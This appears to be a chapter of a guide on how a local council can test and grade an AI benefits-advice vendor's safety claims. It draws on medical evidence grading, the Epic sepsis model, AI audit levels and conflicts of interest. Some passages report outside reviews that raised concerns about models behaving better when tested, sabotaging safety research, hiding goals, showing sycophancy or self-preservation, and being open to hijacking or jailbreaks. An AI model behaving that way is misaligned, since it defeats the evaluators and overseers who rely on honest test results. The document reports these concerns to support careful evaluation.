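|---|---|---|
| The vendor tests 3,000 unrelated prompts of its own on the old version | Imprecision | Very low |
| Benefits specialists mark the vendor's 2,000 answers again | Risk of bias | Very low |
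| The vendor gives 2,000 real enquiries to the current version | Indirectness | Very low |
| The council runs the current version in silent mode on 3,000 random enquiries, and specialists mark the answers | All four | High |

For the silent-mode test, the council would draw the enquiries separately and at random, so it wouldn't need to adjust for the design effect that reduced the vendor's 2,000 prompts to an effective sample of about 300. It would also know about every run, because it would do the test itself. If the specialists also marked the advisers' replies to the same enquiries, without knowing who had written them, the council could answer the second part of its question too.

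The check would mainly require the specialists' time. At five minutes per answer, marking 3,000 answers would take 250 hours, or 500 hours with the advisers' replies. The council would also need to find no serious errors in a sample of that size. To allow up to three, it would have to mark 7,800 answers, which would take 650 hours.

Marking a pilot of 300 answers would take only 25 hours. If the specialists found no serious errors, the grade would rise to moderate at best, because the plausible range for the error rate would still extend to 1%, ten times the threshold. If they found two, the council would have strong evidence against the vendor's claim, because an assistant with exactly 1 serious error per 1,000 answers would produce two or more in the pilot less than 4% of the time, whereas one with 10 per 1,000 would do so about 80% of the time. It therefore makes sense to run the pilot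 first and mark thousands of answers only if the assistant passes.

### How much assessors agree

GRADE makes judgements easier to examine, but people still have to make them. Clarity Research's *Core GRADE* page says that ratings should reflect assessors' "educated, thoughtful gestalts", or informed overall impressions. Two careful assessors can therefore reach different grades.

Reviewers may disagree about the risk of bias. Guyatt, Wang and colleagues report that studies have found low agreement between people using RoB 2, a leading tool for randomised trials, and that teams often use the first version of ROBINS-I incorrectly. Review teams also set different thresholds for high risk. One counted a trial as high risk if it failed a single item, while another required three failures out of eight. Guyatt and colleagues think a threshold of one or two failures is reasonable, but doubt that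 anyone will ever establish the right number, because nobody knows how often a risk of bias actually distorts a result.

Experts on AI benchmarks disagree as well. In Bean and colleagues' review, a second person assessed 46 of the papers. Agreement averaged 0.524 on a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. On a yes-or-no question, that means the two reviewers would give the same answer about 76% of the time. The other papers had only one main reviewer each, so the review's percentages are not accurate to the decimal places reported.

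The council should have two people grade the evidence separately, compare their reasons and record any disagreement that remains. Disagreement over one reduction wouldn't change the grade in this case, because an assessor would have to reject two of the four to raise it even to low. With better evidence, one disputed reduction could decide whether the council rates its certainty high or moderate.

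AI safety doesn't yet appear to have an established equivalent of GRADE. Bean and colleagues offer a checklist for people who design benchmarks, but it doesn't produce a grade. Ulurmak and Kurban reviewed 373 studies and labelled their confidence in each as high, moderate or low, based largely on whether it was peer reviewed and how fully it reported its methods, but they call these labels "comparative aids rather than formal certainty grades". They also found no single broad safety protocol that developers apply consistently to the leading models. For now, a council that uses another council's grade needs to read the reasons behind it, because the two councils may have started their grading at different levels or used different thresholds.

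## Repeating the tests independently

The vendor's only test leaves the council with very low certainty, so the council needs replication, in which people other than those who made the claim repeat the test. In *Third-Party Assessments* (2025), the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for leading AI developers, distinguishes between rerunning a developer's test, reviewing its method, and testing the same claim in a different way. Buyers can also try the product on their own cases.

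| Kind of repeat | What it can reveal | What it can't reveal | What the tester needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rerunning the developer's test | Wrong scores, missed errors, results that depend on small changes in wording | Whether the test was a good one | The same version, prompts, settings and scoring rules |
| Reviewing the method | A test that measures the wrong thing, or a conclusion that goes beyond the results | Mistakes made while running the test | Full documents, some of them confidential |
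| Testing the claim another way | Whether the result depends on the developer's choice of method | Why the results differ, unless both sides explain their methods | The model, sometimes with its safeguards off |
| Testing on the buyer's own cases | How often the product fails the buyer's own users | Very rare failures, or performance elsewhere | The finished product, real cases and people to mark the answers |

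Suppose benefits specialists reran the vendor's 2,000 prompts on the older version the vendor had tested and also found no serious errors. This would confirm that the vendor reported its result correctly and that its AI grader hadn't missed any serious errors. But the specialists would still have tested only 20 versions of each of 100 questions, and the upper bound on the error rate would still be about 1%.

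A rerun is more useful when the testers read the answers as well as the scores. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the US standards agency NIST, examined transcripts of models attempting Cybench, a set of 40 hacking exercises in which a model must find a hidden string of text. NIST reported three instances of OpenAI's GPT-5 finding a solution online and one of o3 doing so. Someone who saw only the scores would have attributed those successes to hacking skill.

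The council did a simple review of the method when it graded the vendor's test. A reviewer can notice that a test measures the wrong thing, while people who rerun it exactly will only get the same misleading answer. But as the Frontier Model Forum points out, a reviewer can't catch errors that appear only when someone runs the test. Testers who use a different method don't rely on the developer's choices, but if their result disagrees with the developer's, they have to work out whether one result is wrong or both are right about slightly different questions. Researchers and a software company had this problem with a model that predicts sepsis.

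### The Epic sepsis model

Sepsis is a life-threatening reaction to infection, and early treatment saves lives. More than half of US hospitals and health systems use software from Epic Systems, which offers a model that scores each patient's risk of sepsis several times an hour. Staff get an alert when the score passes a threshold. Jercich reports in *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power* that Epic developed and validated the model with data from 405,000 patient encounters.

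Epic measured the accuracy of its sepsis model by the area under the curve (AUC), which is the chance that the model gives a higher score to a randomly chosen patient with sepsis than to a randomly chosen patient without it. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect. Epic reported AUCs from 0.76 to 0.83.

In 2021 researchers at the University of Michigan published what they described as the first independent validation of the model. They checked its scores for about 38,500 hospital stays by more than 27,000 adults at Michigan Medicine, the university's health system. Patients had sepsis in 2,552 of these stays. Fierce Healthcare's *Epic's widely used sepsis prediction model falls short among Michigan Medicine patients* reported an AUC of 0.63. At the hospital's alert threshold, the model flagged 18% of stays but caught only 33% of the sepsis cases. Only 12% of the patients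 it flagged had sepsis.

Epic's figures and the Michigan team's could both be accurate. In the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, Karandeep Singh, one of the researchers, explained that Epic had used billing codes to identify sepsis and had dated its onset from the moment a clinician intervened, for example by ordering antibiotics. The Michigan team used a definition closer to the official ones and left out scores that came after a clinician had acted. Singh said that Epic wasn't wrong in its own analysis. Rerunning Epic's test might therefore have reproduced its figures without showing a hospital how well the model warned its doctors of cases they hadn't noticed.

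Epic replied that the researchers had chosen a low threshold, suitable for a team that wants to check many patients, and had skipped the tuning a hospital should do before using the model. It also said that customers could see the full formula, and that in real use the model would probably have identified 183 patients whom doctors might otherwise have missed.

The threshold doesn't explain the low AUC, because the AUC covers all possible thresholds. A higher threshold would have produced fewer false alarms, but the model already missed two-thirds of the cases and would have missed more. Jercich notes that Michigan's threshold was within Epic's recommended range. Identifying the 183 patients is a real benefit, but the model flagged nearly 7,000 stays, so staff would have had to check about 38 stays for each of those patients. Epic's point about tuning is stronger, because a model adjusted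 to a hospital's own patients might well do better there.

Hospitals can't safely rely on each other's results either. Researchers later compared the Epic sepsis model's performance at nine hospitals, using more than 800,000 patient encounters. According to the University of Michigan's *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors*, the model did worse at hospitals where more patients had sepsis, cancer or several illnesses at once.

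#### Later versions and studies

Epic began work on a new version in February 2021, before the Michigan study came out, and released it in August 2022, according to *Epic overhauls sepsis algorithm* (Becker's Hospital Review, 2022). Epic also switched to an international consensus definition of sepsis.

In later studies, the result depended heavily on which scores the researchers counted. *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment* (Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues, 2024) tested the first version again. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) tested the second version in four health systems that had tuned it to their own patients. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* (Tuttle, Maas and colleagues, 2026) tested the second version without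 tuning at three hospitals around Boston.

| Study | Version and sample | Scores counted | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kamran and colleagues | First, 77,582 stays | All scores up to discharge | 0.87 |
| Kamran and colleagues | First, same stays | Only those before the patient met the definition of sepsis | 0.62 |
| Kamran and colleagues | First, same stays | Only those before clinicians also began tests or treatment | 0.47 |
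| Wong and colleagues | Second, 227,091 encounters | Those before sepsis, one result per encounter | 0.82 to 0.92 |
| Tuttle and colleagues | Second, 31,951 stays | The highest score, one result per stay | 0.86 |
| Tuttle and colleagues | Second, same stays | Predictions throughout the stay, judged separately | 0.62 |

The first version did no better than chance before clinicians had acted, when a warning would be most useful. Jenna Wiens, one of Kamran's co-authors, suspected that some of the model's input data reflected the clinicians' own suspicions of sepsis. Epic replied, in Becker's Hospital Review's *Epic's AI sepsis model faces hurdles, study finds*, that other organisations had used the model in different ways and had published evidence that patients benefited. Such evidence could be more useful to a hospital than an AUC if the studies compared similar patients with and without the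 alerts.

The second version of Epic's sepsis model did about as well as Epic had said. Epic had reported AUCs of 0.83 to 0.86, and the AUC was lower at only one of the four health systems, where it was 0.82. Wong and colleagues also ran the first version on the same patients, and the second did better at every site. But a hospital couldn't have just copied another's threshold. To catch 60% of sepsis cases, one site needed a threshold of 14 out of 100 and another needed 37. At those thresholds, between 13% and 26% of the patients flagged had sepsis. The researchers also followed Epic's advice to ignore scores from the first hour if the patient had no blood count yet, which left out 30% of the sepsis cases at Michigan.

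Tuttle and colleagues found about six false alerts for every true one when they judged each patient's stay as a whole, but 24 when they judged each prediction separately. A manager counting the patients the model catches needs the result per stay, while a nurse who has to answer every alert needs the result per prediction. An AI buyer should make a similar choice in its scope, as the council did when it decided to count whole answers.

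### How much access outside testers need

A hospital could test Epic's model on its own patients because it already had the scores and the medical records. An outsider who wants to check an AI developer's claims usually needs material the company doesn't publish. In January 2026, *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues) proposed four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) to describe how far readers can rely on an audit of a leading developer.

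| Level | Length and rough cost | Access | What auditors can find | What they could miss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | Weeks to a few months; $300,000 to $600,000 | Several versions through an API, with filters on or off; a few internal documents | Dangerous abilities that standard tests bring out; obvious failures of safeguards | Differences between documents and practice; any deliberate concealment |
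| AAL-2, moderate | Several months; $1 million or more | Some of the model's inner workings, samples of test logs, staff interviews | Carelessness; selective reporting of good results | Problems in areas they didn't sample; sophisticated fraud |
| AAL-3, high | Several years; several million dollars a year | Every model in full, and authority to examine any decision | Most concealment; large training runs that the company hid | Tampering with the monitoring; collusion |
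| AAL-4, very high | Continuous; several million dollars a year | Tamper-evident records, hardware checks, unannounced inspections | Deliberate deception, including fairly small hidden training runs | Entirely new ways of evading the checks |

Brundage and colleagues describe the costs as very uncertain. They considered AAL-1 achievable immediately and expected AAL-2 to be ready by mid-2026 if companies agreed on methods and ways to protect their secrets. They thought the upper two levels might follow in 2027 with heavy investment. They recommend AAL-1 as the minimum for leading models and AAL-2 as the next goal for the most advanced companies.

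Our council can't afford to commission such an audit, but it can ask which level a published one reached. At AAL-1, the auditors accept most of what the company tells them. They might report that three weeks of testing found no evidence that a model could reliably help with new kinds of cyberattack. That wouldn't prove the model can't. At AAL-2, auditors repeat a sample of the company's tests and check that the model they examined is the one customers use. Each of these checks would have helped with the vendor's evidence, since the council suspects that some tests are missing and knows that the model has changed.

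An audit of a developer covers risks such as theft of the model, which matter to the council but have little to do with the model's error rate. *Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems* (Kim, Kuehnert and colleagues, 2026), from Carnegie Mellon University, is closer to what the council needs. It sets out a review of a single AI system and the people who build, run and use it. Reviewers interview each group, compare the answers and technical records with a list of good practices, and write a report with recommendations. The researchers tried the review on a public agency's tool for allocating housing assistance and a private firm's tool for labelling documents. They found early signs that it was usable and picked up problems specific to each system. But they ran both trials themselves, and only six outside experts commented on the design.

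### Outside checks of leading models in 2025 and 2026

METR, a research organisation that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, has reviewed several of Anthropic's arguments about risk without rerunning all the tests behind them. In its *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026), METR considered whether Claude Opus 4.6 might act on its own in ways that contribute to a later catastrophe, for instance by sabotaging safety research. Anthropic gave METR the full report, including five passages removed from the public version, and answered more than two dozen questions. METR judged that publishing the five passages would have had some downside for Anthropic and added little to the public's understanding of the risk, although it thought Anthropic could have released some of the information in one of them.

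METR agreed with Anthropic that the risk was "very low but not negligible", but found significant weaknesses in the reasoning. Anthropic's main evidence about the limits of the model's abilities was a small survey of its own employees. METR also worried that the model might behave better when it detected a test, and was unsure about Anthropic's claim that the model was very unlikely to be able to hide harmful goals. METR was more confident in its conclusion because the public had already been using the model for weeks without a major incident.

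In May, METR (2026) was more critical of another Anthropic argument, that Opus 4.6 and weaker models posed very little risk of causing a catastrophe by automating research and development. Anthropic had counted a missing survey answer as a "no". METR said it would probably have disagreed with the conclusion if it had seen only the report's evidence, but it accepted the conclusion because of its own tests and the lack of public reports that the model had automated research in any key field. A buyer can likewise reject a vendor's argument without assuming that the claim is false.

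Companies don't have to invite such reviews. When Anthropic published its next risk report in August, the trust that can request an outside review hadn't done so, according to Zvi Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Risk Report* (2026).

Government institutes more often run their own tests on the models. Digital Watch's *US AI models outperform Chinese rival DeepSeek* reported a comparison that CAISI published in September 2025, covering three models from the Chinese developer DeepSeek and four American ones on 19 benchmarks. NIST said the best American model solved over 20% more of the software engineering and cyber tasks than DeepSeek's best. DeepSeek's models were also far more susceptible to hijacking, a form of prompt injection that diverts an AI agent from its task. CAISI is independent of DeepSeek, but NIST describes it as part of an effort to advance American leadership in AI. A buyer should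 therefore look at how CAISI ran the tests as well as at the results.

NIST has since listed assessments of two newer Chinese models, DeepSeek V4 Pro and GLM-5.2. Anyone can download both, so other researchers can repeat the tests on exactly the same models. They can't do that when a model runs only on its developer's computers, and an institute may then depend on the developer for access, as the UK AI Security Institute did when it tested Mythos 5 before release.

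OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's models in 2025. Technology Magazine's *What Can We Learn from OpenAI & Anthropic's AI Safety Test?* lists four OpenAI models and two Claude models, and reports that both companies temporarily relaxed some external safeguards. According to Engadget's *OpenAI and Anthropic conducted safety evaluations of each other's AI systems*, Anthropic looked for sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear), self-preservation and willingness to help with misuse, among other things. VentureBeat's *OpenAI-Anthropic cross-tests expose jailbreak and misuse risks* reported that both companies found that reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering, resisted attempts to bypass their safeguards better than general chat models such as GPT-4.1.

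Rival developers have the skill to find faults in each other's models and a commercial reason to look for them. But because safeguards were relaxed for these tests, the results reflect how the models behave better than how the products people use behave. None of the outside checks described here measured errors in advice about British benefits, so the council has to run its own test.

### Planning the council's test

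The pilot of 300 answers didn't rule out the assistant, so the council prepares a full test in silent mode.

1. The council writes a protocol, a dated plan that fixes the question, the number of enquiries, the definition of a serious error and the analysis before anyone sees an answer. It asks the vendor to comment on the plan, because a vendor that has accepted the definition will find it harder to dispute the result.
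2. It draws 6,000 new benefits enquiries at random, none of which the vendor has seen, and removes names and other personal details. A random sample will contain few enquiries in Polish, for example, so the council marks an extra set of those and reports it separately.
3. The vendor sets up the assistant exactly as residents would use it, and agrees in writing not to change the model, instructions, documents or filters during the test.
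4. The assistant answers each enquiry once for the main result. The council then repeats 200 of the enquiries five times each to see how much the answers vary. It doesn't add these to the main count, because they aren't independent.
5. Benefits specialists mark the assistant's answers and the advisers' replies to the same enquiries without knowing who wrote which. Staff first put everything into the same format and remove greetings and signatures. A second specialist marks every answer that the first called seriously wrong, along with a random sample of the rest, and a third settles disagreements.

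The advisers' replies should come from their ordinary work, since people who know they are being tested may be unusually careful. The specialists could still recognise the assistant by its style. At the end, the council can ask them to guess whether an adviser or the assistant wrote some of the answers. If they do much better than chance, the council should treat the comparison with more caution.

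#### What can go wrong

A vendor may update the model without telling anyone, sometimes because the developer changed it without telling the vendor. Brundage and colleagues warn that an audit's conclusions can become misleading within days or weeks, and want findings to lapse automatically when the assumptions behind them no longer hold. To detect such changes, the council can ask the assistant the same 50 control questions at the beginning, middle and end of the test. Some differences in wording are normal, but a sudden change in the advice or the number of refusals would be a reason to stop and ask what has changed.

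Varying answers also make individual errors hard to confirm. If the assistant gets an enquiry wrong one time in five, a vendor that tries the enquiry once has an 80% chance of seeing a correct answer, and may say that it can't reproduce the error. The wrong answer would still have harmed the resident who received it. The council should therefore save every answer with the time and version number.

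Sometimes outsiders can't rerun a test. Simula found that some headline results in Anthropic's system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5 depended on internal test software, large computing budgets or settings that customers couldn't use. When Simula published its review, customers couldn't use the models either, because Anthropic had shut them down worldwide to comply with an emergency US export order. A buyer can give less weight to any result that only the developer can produce.

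A vendor's terms of service may forbid customers to probe its safeguards or publish what they find. Brundage and colleagues want governments and developers to protect people who test systems in good faith. Until those protections exist, the council's tender should require the vendor to let the council test the assistant and share the results with other councils.

The remaining obstacle is the cost of the specialists' time. Marking 12,000 answers at five minutes each would take them 1,000 hours, even without the second opinions. Councils with similar enquiries could divide the work, though each would still need a smaller test of its own local rules and documents. The US government is trying something similar. According to NIST, CAISI has agreed to support the testing of AI when the General Services Administration buys it for federal agencies. A buyer that pays someone else to do the testing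 should also find out who else funds the tester.

### The council's results

The assistant makes serious errors in 18 of its 6,000 answers, a rate of 0.30%. The 95% interval, the range of true rates reasonably compatible with this result, runs from 0.18% to 0.47%. Since the whole range is above 0.1%, the test refutes the vendor's claim. If the true rate were 0.1%, the council would have expected about six errors, and fewer than one in 10,000 such tests would find 18 or more.

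The vendor may argue that some of the 18 errors weren't serious, but it would have to be right about at least seven of them for the result to be compatible with a rate of 1 in 1,000. Any errors the specialists missed would make the true rate even higher.

At a rate of 0.30%, residents would receive about 120 seriously wrong answers a month, with a plausible range of roughly 70 to 190. The vendor had promised fewer than 40. The vendor's test found no serious errors, but it needn't have been dishonest. If its 2,000 prompts gave only as much information as about 300 independent ones, an assistant with this error rate had about a 41% chance of making no serious errors. The council's own pilot was no more sensitive, since such an assistant would make fewer than two serious errors in 300 answers about 77% of the time.

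The advisers did worse than the assistant. They made serious errors on 30 of the same 6,000 enquiries, or 0.50%, so they also missed the threshold the council had set for the assistant.

To compare the assistant with the advisers, the council looks only at enquiries that one got wrong and the other got right, since the rest don't help to show which is better. If they never both got the same enquiry wrong, there are 48 such enquiries, of which the assistant got 18 wrong and the advisers 30. If the two were equally reliable, each of the 48 errors would be as likely to come from one as the other, and a split at least this uneven would occur about 11% of the time (p = 0.11). The difference isn't conclusive by the usual 5% standard.

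| | Assistant | Advisers |
|---|---|---|
| Serious errors in 6,000 answers | 18 | 30 |
| Error rate | 0.30% | 0.50% |
| 95% interval | 0.18% to 0.47% | 0.34% to 0.71% |
| Serious errors in 40,000 answers at that rate | 120 | 200 |

The council needs to record which enquiries the assistant and the advisers each got wrong, as well as the totals. If both had got the same ten enquiries wrong, the assistant alone would have been wrong on eight and the advisers alone on 20. The totals would still be 18 and 30, but p would be about 0.04, which would be stronger evidence that the assistant was better.

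With no overlap, the plausible range for the difference runs from about 170 fewer serious errors a month with the assistant to about 10 more. The council would need to test more than 15,000 enquiries, which would take over 2,500 hours of marking, to have an 80% chance of confirming a difference as large as the one it observed. It may reasonably decide it has learned enough to consider whether to buy.

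The council now has high certainty, under its own version of GRADE, that the assistant does not meet the threshold of 1 in 1,000. The assistant probably makes fewer serious errors than the advisers, but the council has to lower its certainty in that comparison by one level, to moderate, because of imprecision.

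## Handling conflicts of interest

The council ran its own test, so the vendor couldn't choose the enquiries or hide a bad result. Most buyers rely more than the council did on evidence from people who have something to gain or lose. A developer may pay an outside evaluator, or decide whether that evaluator can test its next model. Even the council's benefits specialists may have had a conflict of interest, because they were marking the work of colleagues whose jobs the assistant might replace.

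In its policy for advisory committees, last revised in November 2025, NICE (2018) says a conflict of interest exists when a reasonable person would think an interest could influence, or appear to influence, someone's judgement. An honest person can have a conflict under this definition, so a buyer can ask about interests without accusing anyone of dishonesty.

### How much funding affects results

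Medical researchers have studied for decades whether industry sponsorship affects a study's findings. *Industry sponsorship and research outcome* (Lundh, Lexchin and colleagues, 2017), a systematic review published by the health research organisation Cochrane, covered 75 papers that compared industry-sponsored studies of drugs and devices with other studies. Sponsored studies were 27% more likely to find that the product worked and 34% more likely to reach a favourable overall conclusion. If 50 in every 100 other studies found that the product worked, about 64 in every 100 sponsored studies would. The conclusions of sponsored studies also matched their own results less often.

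The usual checks for bias didn't explain the difference. Sponsored studies did about as well as others on randomisation, follow-up and selective reporting, and better on blinding. But a company can run a study properly and still favour its product through the question it asks, for instance by choosing a weak comparator. Our vendor could do the same by comparing the assistant only with its previous version, and a checklist about prompts and marking wouldn't detect this.

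Lisa Bero, one of the reviewers, called the findings "definitive evidence" of bias in drug studies, according to the University of Sydney's *Industry funding biases drug study findings* (2017). But the review rated the evidence as only moderate quality for results and low quality for conclusions. Lundh and colleagues had only four papers to pool on harms, and the estimate was too uncertain to show whether sponsorship mattered. The evidence is therefore weakest for claims about harms, which are the kind that interest a buyer checking safety.

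Companies might also get better results because they sponsor trials of better drugs. Oostrom (2024) tested this in *Funding of Clinical Trials and Reported Drug Efficacy* by comparing trials in which different sponsors had tested the same psychiatric drugs against the same rivals. Wyeth's antidepressant Effexor beat Prozac in 12 of the 14 trials that Wyeth alone had funded, but in only one of three with other funding. Across all the drugs, a drug looked 49% more effective when its maker sponsored the trial. Most of this difference arose because companies hadn't published unfavourable trials. The difference was smaller after 2005, when leading journals began to require researchers to register trials in advance, although other practices changed around the same time.

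Not every study finds such a clear effect. *Commercial funding and estimated intervention effects in randomized clinical trials* (Nejstgaard, Laursen and colleagues, 2023) combined data on 2,725 trials and found no statistically significant link between commercial funding and the size of a treatment's effect. But in a separate analysis of research on trials where the funder was likely to have influenced the work, those trials exaggerated the effect by 12% on average, with a plausible range of 3% to 21%. *Association Between Commercial Funding and Estimated Intervention Effects in Randomized Trials* (Nejstgaard, Clayton and colleagues) describes a larger project covering 4,936 trials. Its preliminary estimate, based on only about a fifth of the data, was that commercially funded trials exaggerated effects by 10%.

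These results suggest that a buyer should ask who controlled a study as well as who paid for it. A university team that takes a vendor's money but chooses its own questions and can publish any result may produce better evidence than an unpaid team that needs the vendor's permission to publish.

### How HTA bodies keep the seller at a distance

NICE's first safeguard is to choose and hire the external assessment groups itself, under its own contracts, as its *External Assessment Group Framework* sets out. The company whose product is under review doesn't award the contract, so the groups have less reason to please it.

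Second, committee members declare their interests when they apply, before each meeting and again at its start. Members of standing committees also do so once a year. The first declaration covers the previous 12 months and any interests they know are coming, such as a new research project. They should also declare older interests that could affect their judgement, such as having helped to develop the product. NICE staff are expected to check applicants' declarations against public sources, including published research and a database of drug companies' payments.

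NICE then decides whether a person who has declared an interest can participate fully, can answer questions but not take part in the decision (partial exclusion), or must stay out of the topic (complete exclusion).

| Interest | NICE's usual response | A similar case for the council |
|---|---|---|
| Paid advice on the product or its comparator | Complete exclusion | A benefits expert whom the vendor paid to improve the assistant |
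| Paid advice to the same company on something unrelated | Declare and take part, unless most of the person's income comes from the company | An expert who advised the vendor on payroll software |
| A job with the maker of a competing product | Complete exclusion, possibly without the confidential papers | An evaluator employed by a rival vendor |
| A published opinion on the product | Declaration or partial exclusion is often enough | A councillor who has praised the assistant in the local paper |
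| Company funding for the person's employer | Usually declaration only | A researcher whose university has a grant from the vendor |

NICE's rules are stricter for chairs, who have more influence over the discussion. NICE also advises against appointing anyone who would probably have to miss more than half of a committee's discussions. It is more flexible with witnesses, because they don't make the decision. In a small field, the only people who understand a product may have helped its maker develop it, but NICE can still invite them to give evidence.

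As a last safeguard, NICE publishes the register of interests, and the minutes record what people declared and what NICE did about it. The company can attend the committee meeting, but only to answer questions and correct factual errors. Our council could also let the vendor correct factual errors by sending it the draft report and a form with one column for each error and another for the evidence that it is wrong.

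### Where the rules have failed

Patient groups tell NICE what it is like to live with a disease or take a drug, and many depend on money from drug companies. *Financial interests of patient organisations contributing to technology assessment* (Mandeville, Barker and colleagues, 2019) covers 53 groups that contributed to 41 NICE appraisals published in 2015 and 2016. In the year of the appraisal or the year before, 38 of the groups (72%) had taken money from the maker of the product or of a competing one.

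NICE's committees knew about only 30 of the 144 interests that the researchers found. NICE's policy hadn't required disclosure of 71 of the other 114, because a group had to declare its funding only if it nominated someone to give evidence, not if it only sent written comments. The researchers had too little data to tell whether the unknown interests had affected NICE's decisions.

NICE changed its policy after the study. Experts must now declare any money that the organisation nominating them has received from the manufacturer, and groups invited to make written submissions must declare their own funding.

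Disclosure doesn't remove a conflict. When NICE assessed the obesity drug semaglutide, representatives of two charities declared payments from its maker, Novo Nordisk, and NICE let them take part. In *UK's NICE must improve its approach to conflicts of interest*, Parvanova and Gentilini argue that declaring the payments wasn't enough, and that people should have to declare interests from more than the past 12 months. According to the article's disclosure, one co-author works for Transparency International UK, which receives funding from the drug company GSK.

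In *How NICE manages potential conflicts of interests of patient experts*, NICE defended its approach by saying that patient experts don't make the decision. Because it already lets the manufacturer into the meeting, it thinks stricter rules for patients would be disproportionate. It also said that a longer declaration period would create more work and rarely lead to an exclusion. That is reasonable for a body that deals with hundreds of experts, but our council has perhaps a dozen people to ask, so it can easily ask about the past three years.

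A buyer also shouldn't rely on the vendor's records of whom it has paid. The University of Bath's *Protecting patients and the NHS through full transparency in industry-NHS collaborations* (2024) criticises England's system for disclosing payments, which the industry created and oversees, and refers to major companies that failed to disclose payments. The council should ask the vendor and the assessor separately about any payments between them and compare their answers.

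### The interests around AI evaluators

AI evaluators have many of the same interests as medical experts. They also depend on developers for access, often to models that nobody else can test.

| Interest | How it could affect an evaluation | What the council should ask |
|---|---|---|
| Payment by the developer | The evaluator softens a finding to win the next contract | How much of the evaluator's income comes from this developer? |
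| Free access to models | The developer can withhold its next model after a critical report | Who can end the access, and on what grounds? |
| Shares or share options | The evaluator loses money if the report damages the company | Does anyone on the team, or a close relative, own any? |
| Past and future jobs | The evaluator judges former colleagues or a possible employer | Who has worked there, and is anyone discussing a job? |
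| Control over publication | The public sees only the favourable reports | Could the developer delay, change or block the report? |

Brundage and colleagues say that developers take part in evaluations voluntarily and have a lot of influence over the terms. Most contracts are confidential, and sometimes the public doesn't learn who did the testing. An evaluator that needs access to future models may feel pressure to leave out a damaging finding, even if no one asks it to. But METR relied on Anthropic for confidential material and still published its criticism of Anthropic's argument about automated research.

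Evaluators who are independent of developers can still have conflicts of interest. A nonprofit whose donors worry about dangerous AI may find it easier to raise money after an alarming result, and a university team may find it easier to publish one. The council should ask every evaluator about funding, including those whose conclusions it likes.

#### FrontierMath

In November 2024 the research institute Epoch AI released FrontierMath, a collection of very hard maths problems. Epoch kept nearly all the problems secret so that developers couldn't train their models on them. The best models at the time solved fewer than 2%. On 20 December OpenAI announced that its new model, o3, had solved about 25%. Epoch didn't disclose OpenAI's support for the benchmark until about then, and some of the mathematicians who wrote the problems hadn't known about it.

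In January 2025 Epoch explained that OpenAI had commissioned 300 of the problems and owned them. OpenAI could see the problems and their solutions, except for a 50-problem holdout set that Epoch was preparing, whose solutions Epoch would keep to itself. OpenAI had agreed verbally not to train on the material. Epoch's associate director, Tamay Besiroglu, said the contract had prevented Epoch from revealing the partnership until around the launch of o3. He accepted that Epoch should have negotiated harder for the right to tell its contributors.

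There is no public evidence that OpenAI trained o3 on the problems. But a developer that has the problems can gain an advantage without training on them, for instance by using them to choose between versions of a model. The public release of o3 solved about 10% when Epoch tested it in April 2025. OpenAI's earlier score may still have been accurate, because OpenAI had tested a different version, possibly with more computing power and on a different selection of problems.

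A holdout set helps, but 50 problems are too few to detect a modest advantage. If a model solved 12 of them (24%), the 95% confidence interval would run from about 13% to 38%. Epoch could have detected a large drop from the score on the other problems, but not one of a few percentage points.

The same thing could happen with benefits advice if our vendor paid a university to write 500 test questions and then advertised the assistant's score on the "independent" test. The council should ask who owns the questions, whether the vendor saw them before the test, and whether the university could have published a bad score.

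#### Evaluators' rules on payment

Most organisations that assess AI get their funding from a mixture of philanthropy and payments from leading developers, according to Brundage and colleagues. METR has said that it doesn't take payment from developers for its evaluations, although it has accepted free model access and computing credits. The government funds the UK AI Security Institute, at £66 million a year according to Brundage and colleagues, so the institute depends on developers only for access.

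METR and seven other organisations founded the AI Evaluator Forum in December 2025 to agree on common standards. Under the first standard, AEF-1, an evaluator's payment can't depend on its findings, and the evaluator must disclose conflicts such as financial dependence on a developer. A buyer can ask whether an evaluator followed AEF-1, but should still ask how large the payments were.

### Who should pay for the assessment

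Brundage and colleagues warn that auditors who compete for contracts from the companies they audit may end up "rubber stamping" claims, as they say happened in financial auditing before the 2008 crisis. They describe several alternatives but don't recommend one, because there is little evidence about which works best. The table adds payment by a single buyer and payment by government.

| Who pays | Main advantage | Main risk |
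|---|---|---|
| Developer | Early access to models, documents and staff | The assessor wants to be hired again |
| One buyer | The test answers the buyer's own question | High cost, and little access beyond the finished product |
| Several buyers together | Lower cost for each and more bargaining power | Some buyers wait for others to pay |
| Insurer | It loses money if it underestimates the risk | It may ignore harms that never lead to a claim |
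| Levy on developers | Steady funding that no single company controls | The industry may control the body that spends it |
| Government | Public funding, sometimes with access to secret material | Political aims can affect what it tests |

Insurance would work better for harms that victims are likely to notice. If an AI system shut down a factory, the owner would probably claim, so the insurer would want an accurate estimate of the risk. But a resident who misses an appeal deadline because of an AI system's bad advice may never discover the mistake. The insurer would then lose nothing, so it would have little reason to pay for a test for such errors.

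#### Sharing a test between councils

For our council, the most practical alternative is to share the work of testing with other buyers. If ten councils each did about 250 hours of marking, they could run a test large enough to have a good chance of showing whether the assistant beats the advisers. Each could then spend another 25 hours marking 300 answers to questions about its own rules, and would still do little more than a quarter of the work our council did alone.

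The shared result would apply only to councils using the same version of the assistant with the same instructions and filters, and only to enquiries about national benefits. Council tax support varies between English councils, so each would have to test that locally. As in the pilot, 300 answers without an error would rule out only error rates above 1%.

A group of buyers can have conflicts too. A council that already uses the assistant may want a good result to justify its decision, so a council that hasn't bought it should lead the test. The group should publish its protocol before testing starts and agree to release the results whatever they are. It could also require members to contribute before they see the detailed findings, so that councils have less reason to wait for a free report.

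Ten councils also have more influence than one, because a vendor that might refuse to show its prompts to a single potential customer has more to lose by refusing ten.

### The case for developer-funded testing

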